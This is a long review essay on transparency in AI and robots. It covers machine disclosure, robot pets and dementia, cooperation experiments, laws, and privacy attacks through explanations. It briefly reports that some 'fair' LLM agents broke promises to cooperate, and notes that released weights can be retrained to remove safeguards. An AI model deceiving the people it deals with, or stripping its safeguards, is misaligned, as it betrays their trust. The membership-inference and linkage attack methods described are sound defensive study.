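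The reply is clearly right about information meant for different people, since a log that only an accident investigator opens takes none of the user's attention. The Bath experiments also partly support the reply, since their diagram hid the lower levels of the robot's plan and still nearly doubled observers' scores. But no group saw the full plan, so the experiments can't show that the short version was better than the full one.

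Within a single audience, most people don't ask for more information. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people open more links. A short explanation can also satisfy people before they look further. Participants opened links slightly less often when the answer came with an explanation (25.0% against 28.2% for correct answers), although that difference could be due to chance.

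Even a notice at the top of the page can go unread. Prajod and colleagues began with 40 readers and had to exclude six who had missed or skipped the notice in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. In *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues require that people receive the information. A bank that discloses its model's main weakness three clicks down doesn't meet this requirement, because most of its officers will never see it.

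Layers therefore reduce clutter, but they give little help to people who don't know there is anything to ask about. The warning about the three-bathroom apartment worked because it appeared unprompted in the one case where people needed it. Kizilcec similarly proposes showing an explanation when a grade is worse than the learner expected. A bank could keep its scorecard's arithmetic behind a button and alert the officer whenever an application looks unlike the past cases used to build the model. This depends on the software recognising the unusual case, which is not guaranteed, as Theodorou and colleagues point out about robots that report their own unexpected behaviour.

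## Should a robot reveal that it is a machine when that makes it less useful?

The most basic thing a companion robot can disclose is that it is a machine. That takes one sentence, so it won't overload anyone with information, but it may weaken the effect people want from the robot. A widower who talks to a robot dog every evening may get less comfort from it if it keeps reminding him that it feels nothing.

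The best-known rule on the subject is the fourth of the Principles of Robotics, which a group of mostly British academics drafted in 2010 at a retreat run by the research councils EPSRC and AHRC. It forbids designing robots "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". As Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) explain in *Principles of Robotics*, the drafters welcomed robot toys that comfort people who cannot keep a pet. But they feared that once an owner became attached, the maker could claim that the robot had needs or desires and charge the owner or the family for them, such as monthly "food" for a robot dog that whimpers when the subscription lapses.

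Joanna Bryson, one of the drafters, gives another example in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), of an owner who hires a house sitter so that the robot won't be lonely. Bryson recalls that the academics at the retreat were strikingly unanimous about the danger. All of them had seen people become confused about what robots are, and thought companies and governments could exploit that confusion, for instance by blaming a robot for harm that its makers had caused.

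The principle still allows some illusion. Boden and colleagues think a robot may give an impression of real intelligence, and that this is sometimes desirable, provided that anyone who owns or meets the robot can find out what it really is. They call this being able to "lift the curtain", and suggest a visible bar code or a public register where a parent could look up what a toy does. This requirement is much weaker than having the robot announce that it is a machine every time it meets someone.

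The drafters found this principle the hardest of the five to phrase, and their plain-language version is weaker than the formal one. It prohibits only the use of "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable people. A charity that gives away lifelike robot cats with no label or manual exploits nobody, so it complies with the plain-language version. But it arguably breaches the formal one, because the new owners have no way to find out that the cats are machines.

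### How openness could spoil a companion

Wortham and Theodorou (2017), in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, start from the argument that people can trust a robot if they can see what it is doing, and will get more use out of it if they trust it. This is plausible for a robot with a practical job. The paper cites a 2006 study of an American hospital where nurses kept wondering whether a robot was malfunctioning or they had made a mistake themselves. Some nurses mistook the robot's correct behaviour for errors.

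The argument is weaker for a companion robot. One complication is that trust and transparency can replace each other, since a person who can check everything a robot does has less need to trust it. The larger problem is that a companion robot is partly meant to be trusted. If seeing how it works makes its owner trust it less, the robot becomes less useful even though it runs perfectly.

Wortham and Theodorou suggest why this might happen. People feel companionship with things they see as having agency, meaning beliefs and aims of their own. Attention from a creature with its own interests is flattering because the creature could have attended to something else. A robot that exists only to keep someone company has no other interests, so its attention may seem worthless once its owner understands this. An owner who understands the program may also see the robot as less intelligent.

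They call this "merely hypothesis" and mention television as a possible counterexample. Everyone knows that a television set has no agency, yet having one on in the corner gives some people a sense of company. They think a robot can be transparent and still emotionally engaging, and they planned trials in a setting such as a retirement home to test whether openness makes people more or less attached. Bryson similarly notes that readers become attached to characters they know are fictional. In Bryson's view, there is no trade-off to debate until roboticists who say their robots need deception show by experiment that nothing else works.

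Some evidence contradicts the hypothesis. Viewers of Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson's video were more likely to call the robot "thinking" when they saw the live diagram, the opposite of what the argument about agency predicts. *Here's Looking at You, Robot* (2023) describes a laboratory study in which people debated a moral dilemma with a robot. Extra information on a screen made the robot seem more competent but did not affect how warm it seemed or how much of a mind people thought it had. In support of the hypothesis, *Robots and Transparency* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which transparency lowered people's opinion of a robot, and a warning that assistive robots may become awkward to deal with if they are too open about the information they process. None of these studies followed lonely people over months to see whether an openly mechanical pet still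 comforted them, so the central claim remains untested.

In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez (2020) worries that humanlike expressions can obscure how a robot reaches its decisions. Designers can add these expressions so that people can predict the robot as they would predict a person, by guessing what it "wants". But a worried frown doesn't show which calculation produced the robot's advice, and may hide the fact that there was one. Páez finds little evidence that such features build trust. A patient's doctors and the regulator will care how a companion robot reaches its judgements, even if the patient doesn't.

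### An experiment with true and false labels

The best direct evidence that disclosure makes a machine less useful comes from a game rather than from companionship. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) report it in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Part of their motivation was Google Duplex, a voice assistant that said "um" and "ah" while booking tables by telephone and could pass for a human caller.

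They used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a typical version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player therefore always scores more by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating score much more than two who keep defecting.

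The 698 participants, recruited online, each played at least 50 rounds with the same partner. The researchers varied who the partner was and, separately, what they told the participant.

| | Participants told "human" | Participants told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was a human | 170 | 180 |
| Partner was a bot | 160 | 188 |

Half of the labels were false, so the researchers could separate people's reaction to the word "bot" from their reaction to how the bot played. The bot used a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives a lapse and punishes prolonged defection.

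Regardless of how their partner was labelled, people cooperated with bots in 46% of rounds and with humans in 41%. But the label "bot" lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, or roughly five rounds in a game of 50. The difference was not significant in the first round, but it was by the second, and it lasted to the end. Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real humans did, while honestly labelled bots got less until late in the game, when they caught up only because cooperation between humans had declined.

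Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as a human. The advice had essentially no effect on how these people behaved.

The study's strong design shows that the label itself changed behaviour. But it covers only one kind of usefulness, and the researchers point out that disclosure may help in other settings. Someone may find it easier to complain about a product to a machine, because there is nobody to embarrass. The players also could not talk to each other, which turned out to matter.

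### Partners that can talk

The penalty persisted when language models replaced the older algorithm. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT sometimes made decisions on behalf of another participant, who kept the winnings. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated 49% of the time when ChatGPT decided and 56% when the human did. In a game that required them to trust their partner with money, 62% trusted ChatGPT and 74% trusted a human. When they didn't know which of the two was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a human. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played three long games against GPT-4 Turbo but were told that their opponent was a human, a rule-based program or a language model. The description alone significantly changed most of the study's measures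 of cooperation, though the sample was small.

The penalty shrank or disappeared in newer experiments that let players exchange messages. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) told 1,152 people truthfully whether their partners were humans or machines and let them chat before each choice. People cooperated about as much with agents instructed to balance their own interest with the common interest as they did with humans. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated. The main results were the same when the researchers didn't tell people whether their partners were humans or machines.

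Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, ran a repeated game in a laboratory with 234 people, most of whom knowingly played against GPT-5.2. Without chat, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before each game raised this to 84%. With a conversation before every round, they cooperated 85% of the time, about eight points more than with a human partner under the same rules. That difference was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games.

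These results don't overturn the 2019 finding. Anwar and Georgalos never disguised the AI, so their study doesn't show what a disguise would have gained. Wang and colleagues withheld the truth in one version but told no lies. Anwar and Georgalos's AI also opened nearly every game by cooperating and seldom defected first, so people may have been responding to an unusually reliable partner. The newer work does show that an openly artificial partner can do as well as a human one. There are also remedies other than conversation. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues found that the penalty disappeared in a group game with nearly 2,000 people once players could both reward and punish one another.

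A company that wants its booking assistant to pass as human because callers hang up on machines should therefore try improving the assistant first. If an honest version can work as well, the company doesn't have to choose between transparency and usefulness. This penalty for disclosure also differs from the one people face when they admit to using AI, because it makes the machine itself less useful.

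Disclosing that it is a machine is also only one part of a robot's honesty. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the "fair" agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then defected, yet they got more cooperation than the agents that always kept their word. A designer who looked only at cooperation rates would pick the agent that discloses it is a machine but breaks some of its promises.

### When does a robot's deception wrong someone?

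Suppose a machine works only if people take it for a human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with the machine must decide whether to allow this, because anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a bot cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. People would have to agree on a general policy beforehand, much as orchestras agreed to hold auditions behind a screen. The comparison is imperfect, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues partly acknowledge. An audition jury knows that the screen hides something, whereas a caller who takes a bot for a human believes something false.

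The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, responding in Nature Middle East (2019) to the experiment, hoped for "a right to know in most situations", and at a minimum wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He added that developers who pursue efficiency can easily overlook the benefits of dealing with another person because those benefits are hard to measure.

Few owners mistake robot pets for people, so the question they raise is whether a robot may act as if it had feelings. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that owners benefit significantly from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is, and that people have a duty, though a weak one, to see the world accurately. On this strict view, the delusion is wrong even if the owner is happy and nobody profits.

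Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey put more weight on consequences. In a 2021 article, they argue that a robot can deceive people even when nobody intends it to, because its appearance and behaviour lead them to overestimate what it can do or feel. They consider the deception wrong when it does harm, for example when relatives visit an older person less because the robot seems to be enough company. Vulnerable people are at particular risk because they are least able to correct the false impression.

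In 2020 the legal philosopher John Danaher distinguished three kinds of robot deception. A robot may misrepresent the outside world, as when it falsely tells a resident that her daughter phoned. It may signal a capacity it lacks, as when a purr suggests affection. Or it may hide a capacity it has, as when its camera keeps recording after it has turned its head away. Danaher thinks hiding a capacity is the most serious case and compares it to betrayal. He doubts that the purr counts as deception, because behaviour is the main evidence anyone has of what others feel, and a robot that consistently behaves as if it cared gives the same evidence.

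That last step is hard to accept for present robot pets, because people know how a robot cat works, and its design documents are evidence about its feelings that nobody has about a friend's. But the distinction between the purr and the camera doesn't depend on that step. The purr comforts the owner, and she can enjoy it while knowing what produces it. Hiding the camera does nothing for her comfort. The Sharkeys and Danaher would both condemn hiding the camera. They disagree mainly about the purr, and the Sharkeys would ask what it leads to.

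### A robot cat for a woman with dementia

Suppose a care home gives a robot cat to a resident with moderate dementia. She strokes it, it purrs, and she calls it by the name of a cat she once owned. She is calmer in the afternoons. Should the staff keep telling her that it is a machine?

Designers should first find out how much of a robot's benefit depends on people believing it is alive. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial of Paro, a robotic seal, with 415 residents of Australian care homes. Some residents had a working seal, some had the same seal with its electronics disabled, and some had only their usual care. The working seal was better than the disabled one at holding residents' attention and getting them to talk, but showed no clear advantage for mood or agitation. Much of the comfort apparently came from having something soft to hold. But some residents may have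 thought the motionless seal was an animal too, so the trial doesn't show whether it would still comfort people who fully understood what it was.

Whether an illusion wrongs someone normally depends partly on whether they agreed to it, as a theatre audience does. According to Felzmann and colleagues, valid consent usually requires that a person is not coerced, has the capacity to decide, receives the relevant information in an understandable form, has a chance to take it in, and then actively agrees. The resident may fail to meet several of these conditions. Felzmann and colleagues add that methods of transparency that work for other users may not work for people with dementia, and that there is still little evidence about which methods do.

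In practice a relative often decides. A daughter, for example, can be told what her mother cannot use, including what the robot cat records, what it costs and whether the home plans to cut staff time because of it. She can refuse on her mother's behalf if the terms are exploitative, which addresses most of what the EPSRC drafters feared. But her consent does not change what her mother believes. If the mother asks whether the cat is real and a nurse says yes, the nurse has lied to her, even if the daughter consented. The daughter's authority is also limited to protecting her mother's interests and carrying out her known wishes, so it does not cover accepting the cat just to keep the ward quieter.

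The mother's earlier consent would count for more. Soon after her diagnosis, she could say whether she would mind being given a robot cat that she might one day mistake for a living one. This avoids the difficulty that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues identified, because she would agree before the illusion began. There is good reason to ask her, since some people would find the idea charming and others humiliating.

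Without such a statement, constantly reminding her that the cat is a machine still seems wrong. A correction that upsets her and that she forgets within ten minutes doesn't help her. Her comfort outweighs the duty to volunteer the truth, but the duty to be truthful still counts when she asks, and a nurse can usually give a kind and true answer, such as "He's a toy cat, and he purrs when you stroke him." Wortham and Theodorou mention that companion robots might also covertly monitor health. If the cat does this, the home has no comparable excuse for hiding it from the daughter.

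### What the law requires

*Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) proposed a far stricter rule than the EPSRC principle. The rule is named after a nineteenth-century British law that required a person carrying a red flag to walk in front of a motor vehicle. Under Walsh's rule, designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should "identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent". The first requirement would probably forbid a convincing robot cat. The second resembles the announcement that earned the imaginary bear RoboTED level 1 for the general public under the IEEE standard. Walsh concedes that the original law, which Britain dropped in 1896, restricted cars more than safety required.

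The European Union has adopted a rule closer to the second part. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system (Tridwip, 2026, *EU introduces world's first AI law*). The European Commission published guidelines on 20 July. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August* (John, 2026). The EU has postponed some of the Act's other requirements to 2027 and 2028, but the transparency duties already apply (Munteanu, 2026, *AI Act impune deja transparență firmelor*).

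The provider must build the notice into the system, and people must receive it no later than their first interaction. No notice is needed if the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. This exception could cover the robot cat, since any nurse can see that it is a machine. However, under the Act's preamble, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant for them. A maker that sells to dementia wards would therefore be unwise to rely on what is obvious to the staff.

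Article 50 also applies only to AI systems, and a toy that purrs by a few fixed rules may not be one. It requires disclosure only of what the machine is, so a chatbot that has introduced itself as an AI can still tell the widower that it missed him. Article 5 of the Act is closer to the EPSRC drafters' concern, because it prohibits AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age or disability to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A small monthly charge for robot dog food might not count as significant harm.

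American states have written narrower laws. A 2018 California law prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Newer laws deal with companion chatbots. New York's, in effect since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's, in effect since January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Such reminders make sense only if people who know that a companion is a machine can forget it during a long conversation. Both states wrote these laws for software that converses, so they don't cover a robotic cat that only purrs.

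## When do explanations and logs expose personal data?

Some kinds of transparency expose personal data, although a robot can disclose that it is a machine without revealing anything about the people around it. Investigators can explain a robot's accident only if the robot kept records, and those records also describe people. An explanation of one person's result can contain or imply somebody else's data. Developers who publish a model's training data also publish facts about the people in it.

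### A robot's record of a family

Suppose a family's household robot reverses into the grandfather at the top of the stairs, and he falls. Investigators will need the robot's equivalent of a flight recorder, which Winfield and colleagues consider essential. Unlike an aircraft's recorder, which runs in a workplace, this one runs in a home, so a year of its data would show when the family sleeps, who visits and how the grandfather's walking has changed. A log that includes the robot's reasons, as the higher IEEE levels for investigators require, may also contain conclusions about him, such as "slowed down because the person ahead was unsteady".

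*Privacy*, from the HRI Value Compass, an online guide to values in robot design, reports that focus groups saw using a robot at home as completely different from using one in public. Some people don't want others to know that they use a robot at all. The designers have several ways to limit what the log exposes, but each makes investigators' work harder in some way.

| Design choice | More exposing | Less exposing | What investigators lose |
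|---|---|---|---|
| What to log | Video and sound | Distances to obstacles, commands, the robot's movements | Who was there and what they said, though they can ask the family |
| How long to keep it | Everything for a year | The last ten minutes, saved only after a collision or when someone presses a button | Signs of a fault that developed slowly, unless the robot keeps a separate maintenance record |
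| Who can read it | The maker's staff, at any time | An investigator, with a key that the family holds | Time, and possibly the evidence, if the family has something to hide |

With the less exposing choices, three collisions in a year would leave half an hour of saved data instead of 8,760 hours. But an accident that the robot doesn't detect, such as brushing against the grandfather, wouldn't trigger the recorder. By the time the family has helped him up and thought of the button, the robot may have overwritten the data. Keeping the last 24 hours would largely solve this and reduce privacy only modestly, because the log contains no pictures or sound.

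A stored explanation is a personal record too. Suppose the bank's file on the refused borrower omits her debts but notes that they lowered her score by 12 points. The scorecard deducts a point for each €1,000 owed, so anyone who knows this rule can work out that she owes €12,000. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes a similar weakness in services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attackers submitted their own data to learn how the explanations depended on it, then used other customers' explanations to infer those customers' private data. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want organisations to encrypt stored explanations, restrict access to them, delete them after a set time and record who reads them.

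### How an explanation can reveal who was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a man's record was used also learns that he has HIV.

Explanations can help an attacker guess whose data a model was trained on, because models tend to be more confident about records they learned from. When a model is confident, a small change to one fact hardly affects its output, and many explanations report this sensitivity for each fact. The attacker can therefore guess that a person was in the training data if the numbers in the explanation vary little, and that she wasn't if they vary a lot. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains an imitation model on similar data and sees what works best there.

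Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, were the first to study this risk extensively. They trained neural networks on samples from each of six datasets, then tried to identify which records had been in the training data. Half of the records they tested had been, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column shows whether they did better than that using the gradient, a basic measure of how strongly the output reacts to each fact.

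| Data | Records | Model's accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack through explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' purchases | 197,324 | 100% | 75% | Worked |
| Texas hospital stays | 67,330 | 98% | 52% | Worked |
| Images, 100 classes | 60,000 | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
| Images, 10 classes | 60,000 | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
| Diabetic patients | 101,766 | 64% | 61% | Ineffective |
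| US census | 48,842 | 85% | 85% | Ineffective |

The models trained on the records of diabetic patients and on census records did about as well on new people as on the people in their training data. They had memorised little, and no attack on them worked, with or without explanations. The image models had memorised a lot, but their explanations varied too much from one picture to the next to help an attacker.

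Even where the attack worked, an attacker who could already measure the model's error on a record learned nothing more from the explanation. Shokri and colleagues also did no better than guessing when they used explanations from LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that tests the model on altered copies of an application. They are not entirely reassured by this, because LIME's altered copies may be unlike any real case, and if a model has memorised people, a good explanation should arguably reflect that.

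### Why unusual people are more exposed

Some explanations show the training records that most influenced a decision. A person's own record often strongly influences the model's prediction about her, so an attacker can submit her data and check whether the explanation includes her record. Shokri and colleagues tried this on small training sets of about 2,000 records, including one of dog and fish photographs. The table gives the share of training records that the explanations revealed.

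| Group | Share of the data | Revealed when the explanation shows one record | Revealed when it shows five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 100% | 16% | 24% |
| Photographs of birds | 0.6% | 64% | 84% |
| All diabetic patients | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| Patients under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% |
| Everyone in the census data | 100% | 10% | 21% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 21% | 40% |
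| Black people | 10% | 9% | 16% |
| People under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% |

A model can predict a typical patient from hundreds of others like him, so his own record makes little difference. For a young child among mostly adult patients, the model has few similar cases and depends more on the child's own record. Being in a minority doesn't always have this effect. With the census data, the model had to predict who earned more than $50,000. Almost nobody under 20 did, so young people were easy to predict and their own records barely mattered. The figures for the smallest groups are rough, since a group that makes up 0.2% of 2,000 records has only four children per trial.

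Shokri and colleagues used a more systematic attack to recover 1,790 of the 1,800 training photographs, but only 4% to 5% of the patient and census records. They point out that minorities may face an unpleasant choice between good explanations that may reveal their data and poor explanations.

Later research has confirmed that explanations can leak personal data but has not found a standard rate at which they do. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. In one study they review, an attack used the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual to infer whether that person was in a home-credit dataset. It correctly flagged 5.13% of the people in the dataset and wrongly flagged 1% of outsiders. The same attack performed close to chance on several other combinations of data and method.

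### When the explanation is a real customer

The bank could explain its refusal by showing the woman the most similar customer who did get a loan. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) write in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* that developers who want realistic counterfactuals like this one usually restrict them to real training records. They attacked seven explanation methods. Through all seven they could infer whether a record was in the training data, and through four they extracted training data. They had picked methods whose output contains raw values from the training data, so their results don't show that every explanation leaks.

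Suppose the nearest successful applicant is a 36-year-old woman from the same village. She has run its primary school for four years, earns €30,000, owes €9,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 40 + 30 + 20 − 9 − 15 = 66. The bank removes her name, but everyone in the village knows who runs the school, so the refused woman learns about the headteacher's debts. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) calls this an explanation linkage attack.

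Age, home and occupation are quasi-identifiers, facts that don't name anyone but can identify a person when combined. The bank can make them less precise until every combination matches at least k customers, which is called k-anonymity. With k = 3, the explanation might describe "a woman in her thirties from this district who works in education, has held her job for one to five years, earns €30,000, owes €9,000 and has missed one payment". At least three customers match the age, district, occupation and length of service, so a reader can't tell which one owes the €9,000.

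The explanation is also less precise. Someone with these finances scores 51 after one year in her job, 56 after two and 61 after three, and the bank requires 60. The description therefore covers two lengths of service that lead to refusal and three that lead to a loan. The refused woman has held her job for two years, so she could pay her debts down to €9,000, match the financial details exactly and still be refused.

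Goethals and colleagues use a metric they call pureness to measure how valid such blurred explanations remain. They found that quality suffers less when the bank groups only the explanations than when it groups the whole dataset. In *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), even grouping records in pairs usually protected sensitive facts better but greatly reduced validity, and one type of attack still often succeeded. Grouping also doesn't hide a fact that everyone in the group shares, so if all three customers had missed a payment, the reader would still learn that the headteacher had.

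For a simple scorecard, the bank would do better to tell the woman, "With debts of €5,000 you would have got the loan." This uses only her own data and the scoring rule, and describes no other customer. When a decision depends on hundreds of facts, an invented counterfactual may describe a person who could not exist, which is why a bank might use real records. But invented counterfactuals can also expose personal data. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and Lautraite (2026) inferred who was in the training data from a set of counterfactuals alone, without access to the model.

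### What differential privacy promises and costs

Differential privacy is a guarantee that a result would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. Developers usually provide it by limiting how far a single record can change the model during training and adding random noise. Formally,

Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in S],

where A is the training procedure, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. If an attacker starts with even odds that someone's record was used, the guarantee caps the attacker's certainty at e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). That is about 52% for an ε of 0.1, 73% for 1 and 95% for 3, so a model can be "differentially private" and still protect people very little.

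In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks and benefits on 14,980 brainwave readings, which a model used to predict whether a person's eyes were open. They attacked the model with and without counterfactual explanations.

| Protection | Model's accuracy | Attack's accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack's accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
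| None | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| ε = 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| ε = 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| ε = 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| ε = 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

Counterfactuals helped the attacker in every row and cancelled much of the protection. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the attack did better at ε = 3 than with no protection at all. The leak probably occurred because the developers protected the model, but the method that produced the counterfactuals also used the original training records. Oksuz and colleagues explain that the guarantee extends to an explanation only if the explanation is computed from the protected model alone. The guarantee also doesn't prevent someone from learning a refused borrower's debts by reading the explanation she was given.

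The model lost between 6 and 14 percentage points of accuracy. On a second dataset, which used Wi-Fi signals to tell which building someone was in, accuracy fell from 100% to 86% at ε = 10 and to 40% at ε = 1. The counterfactuals stayed about as close to the original records as before, and the number of facts they altered changed only slightly. But closeness is a narrow measure of quality, because a counterfactual can be close to the original record and still explain a model that now makes many more mistakes.

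Oksuz and colleagues cite a study of image models in which differential privacy substantially damaged both predictions and explanations. Another approach they cite changes only the explanation, by trimming it, masking it or adding noise. This reduced leaks about whether a person's record was in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average, but it offers no comparable guarantee against new attacks. Sanderson and colleagues add that differential privacy usually reduces a model's overall accuracy only a little, but reduces it considerably more for under-represented groups. The people whose records leak most easily may therefore also lose the most accuracy when differential privacy is used to protect them.

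Oksuz and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 2026, found few mature studies of attacks through language models' written explanations. The older results don't transfer easily, because a chatbot gives its explanations in prose, without a list of numbers for an attacker to compare. A simpler danger is that a bank's chatbot, when asked why it refused someone, might look up similar applications and quote one of them. The bank can prevent that by giving the chatbot access only to the applicant's own file.

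### Publishing the training data

Sanderson and colleagues count details of the training data as part of transparency, and publishing the data can let outside researchers find errors that its owners missed. But removing names does not make the data anonymous. Shokri and colleagues used Texas hospital records from files the state had released for public use. The files covered age, race, length of stay, diagnosis and cause of injury. Someone who knows that a 52-year-old coworker spent nine days in a particular hospital after a fall might be able to find her record and read the rest of it.

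People often don't need to see individual records. In the IEEE draft standard, details of the training data are for safety certifiers, not the public. Everyone else could get a summary of where the data came from and how many people of each age and sex it covers. Small counts can still identify someone, so the publisher can add noise to them under differential privacy. *Dealing with Linkage Attacks using Differential Privacy* (2024) discusses, with some qualifications, the claim that this protects people even if someone combines the counts with datasets released later. Grouping records doesn't offer that assurance, because it depends on correctly guessing which facts an outsider might know.

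### Privacy also depends on transparency

Transparency protects privacy when information goes to the person it is about, rather than to someone else as in the cases above. A family, for example, can't object to a recording it doesn't know about. HRI Value Compass treats transparency as a part of privacy, along with the right to be informed about collected data and to see it. Transparency is also one of the basic principles of the GDPR, which requires organisations to tell people what data they collect and why, and lets people ask for a copy.

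A patient who suspects that a company trained a model on her records without permission could use membership inference, normally a privacy attack, to look for evidence. Ezzeddine and colleagues also warn that a model is more likely to count as personal data under the GDPR if it reveals who was in its training data. Its owner might then owe those people information about the model as well as about the original records.

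Transparency and privacy are hardest to reconcile when one record concerns several people. Suppose a family's robot keeps video, and the grandfather asks the maker for a copy of a recording that also shows his granddaughter coming home at three in the morning. Under the GDPR, his right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights of others, so the maker may have to cut her out or blur her before handing it over. The maker would have much less to remove if the robot had logged only distances and movements.

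## When does openness make a system easier to attack or cheat?

A bank that publishes how its loan system works helps honest applicants, but it also helps people who want to abuse the system. An attacker might find a fault in the software and use it to approve a loan that the bank never agreed to. A cheat might instead borrow money from a cousin for a week to get a better score. The bank can repair the fault and still keep its design public, but a repair won't stop the cheat, because the software is already applying the published rule correctly.

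### Why security experts distrust secrecy

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military codes, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals a full description of it, a principle that still guides computer security. In modern terms, only the key, the number or word that unlocks the messages, has to stay secret. An army that loses a key can choose a new one the same day, without having to invent a new cipher as it would if it had relied on a secret design.

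Engineers call reliance on a hidden design "security by obscurity". In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain why the phrase has become a criticism. They accept that hiding the design of a well-defended system can help a little, because it slows attackers down. But secrecy doesn't remove faults, and it keeps away researchers who might have reported them. Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who points out that open code is safer only if people study it and developers promptly repair any faults found.

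They compare security engineering with AI on three points. Security engineers write threat models, which state the attacks a system should withstand and those it does not protect against. AI researchers have put more work into what their models can guarantee than into what they can't. Security engineers also invite outsiders to look for faults, for example by paying "bug bounties", while the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage such research. Finally, most people cannot judge encryption or AI for themselves and often cannot avoid using it, so their trust depends on standards, certificates and expert scrutiny.

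Companies and public bodies once published supposedly anonymous data, such as the viewing histories of Netflix customers, and researchers then identified some of the people in it. Critics had doubted the anonymisation methods for years, but practice changed only after researchers demonstrated attacks that worked. Data owners became more cautious, and computer scientists developed differential privacy. This case is good evidence for publishing attacks, but it also shows the danger of publishing data too readily, since nobody could take the records back.

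### Timing, and flaws that nobody can repair

Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone standing near a hospital's cleaning robot can take control of it. The maker needs 30 days to fix the flaw, and a competent attacker needs five days to exploit it from a published description. If the researcher publishes the full details immediately, attackers will have 25 days to use the flaw before the fix is ready.

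Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher tells the maker privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. Publication then puts the hospital at risk only until it installs the repair. But waiting is also risky, because someone else may find the same fault in the meantime, and a hospital that doesn't know about it won't take the robot off the ward. If the maker never makes a repair, an unlimited delay protects only the maker's reputation. Hall and colleagues report that security researchers still debate the details but widely agree that private warning should come first and some form of publication should follow.

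It is less clear whom to warn about a fault in an AI model. A researcher who gets a chatbot to recite private records from its training data could tell the developer, the organisation that supplied the records or the people they describe. The developer may want to keep the fault quiet, while the people in the records may want to know immediately.

The schedule also depends on the flaw being fixable. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once. If the company has released the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, it can publish a better version but cannot withdraw the old one. Anyone who kept a copy can keep exploiting the flaw or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI may therefore resemble biosecurity more than computer security. After someone publishes instructions for making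 a dangerous virus, no software update can make them useless.

This is the strongest safety reason for withholding details of a model. It is persuasive for the weights of a model that could help someone cause mass harm, and for a working method of defeating safeguards when no fix exists. It is much weaker for a summary of the training data's sources or a list of tasks the model often fails, because users need this information and it usually gives an attacker little help.

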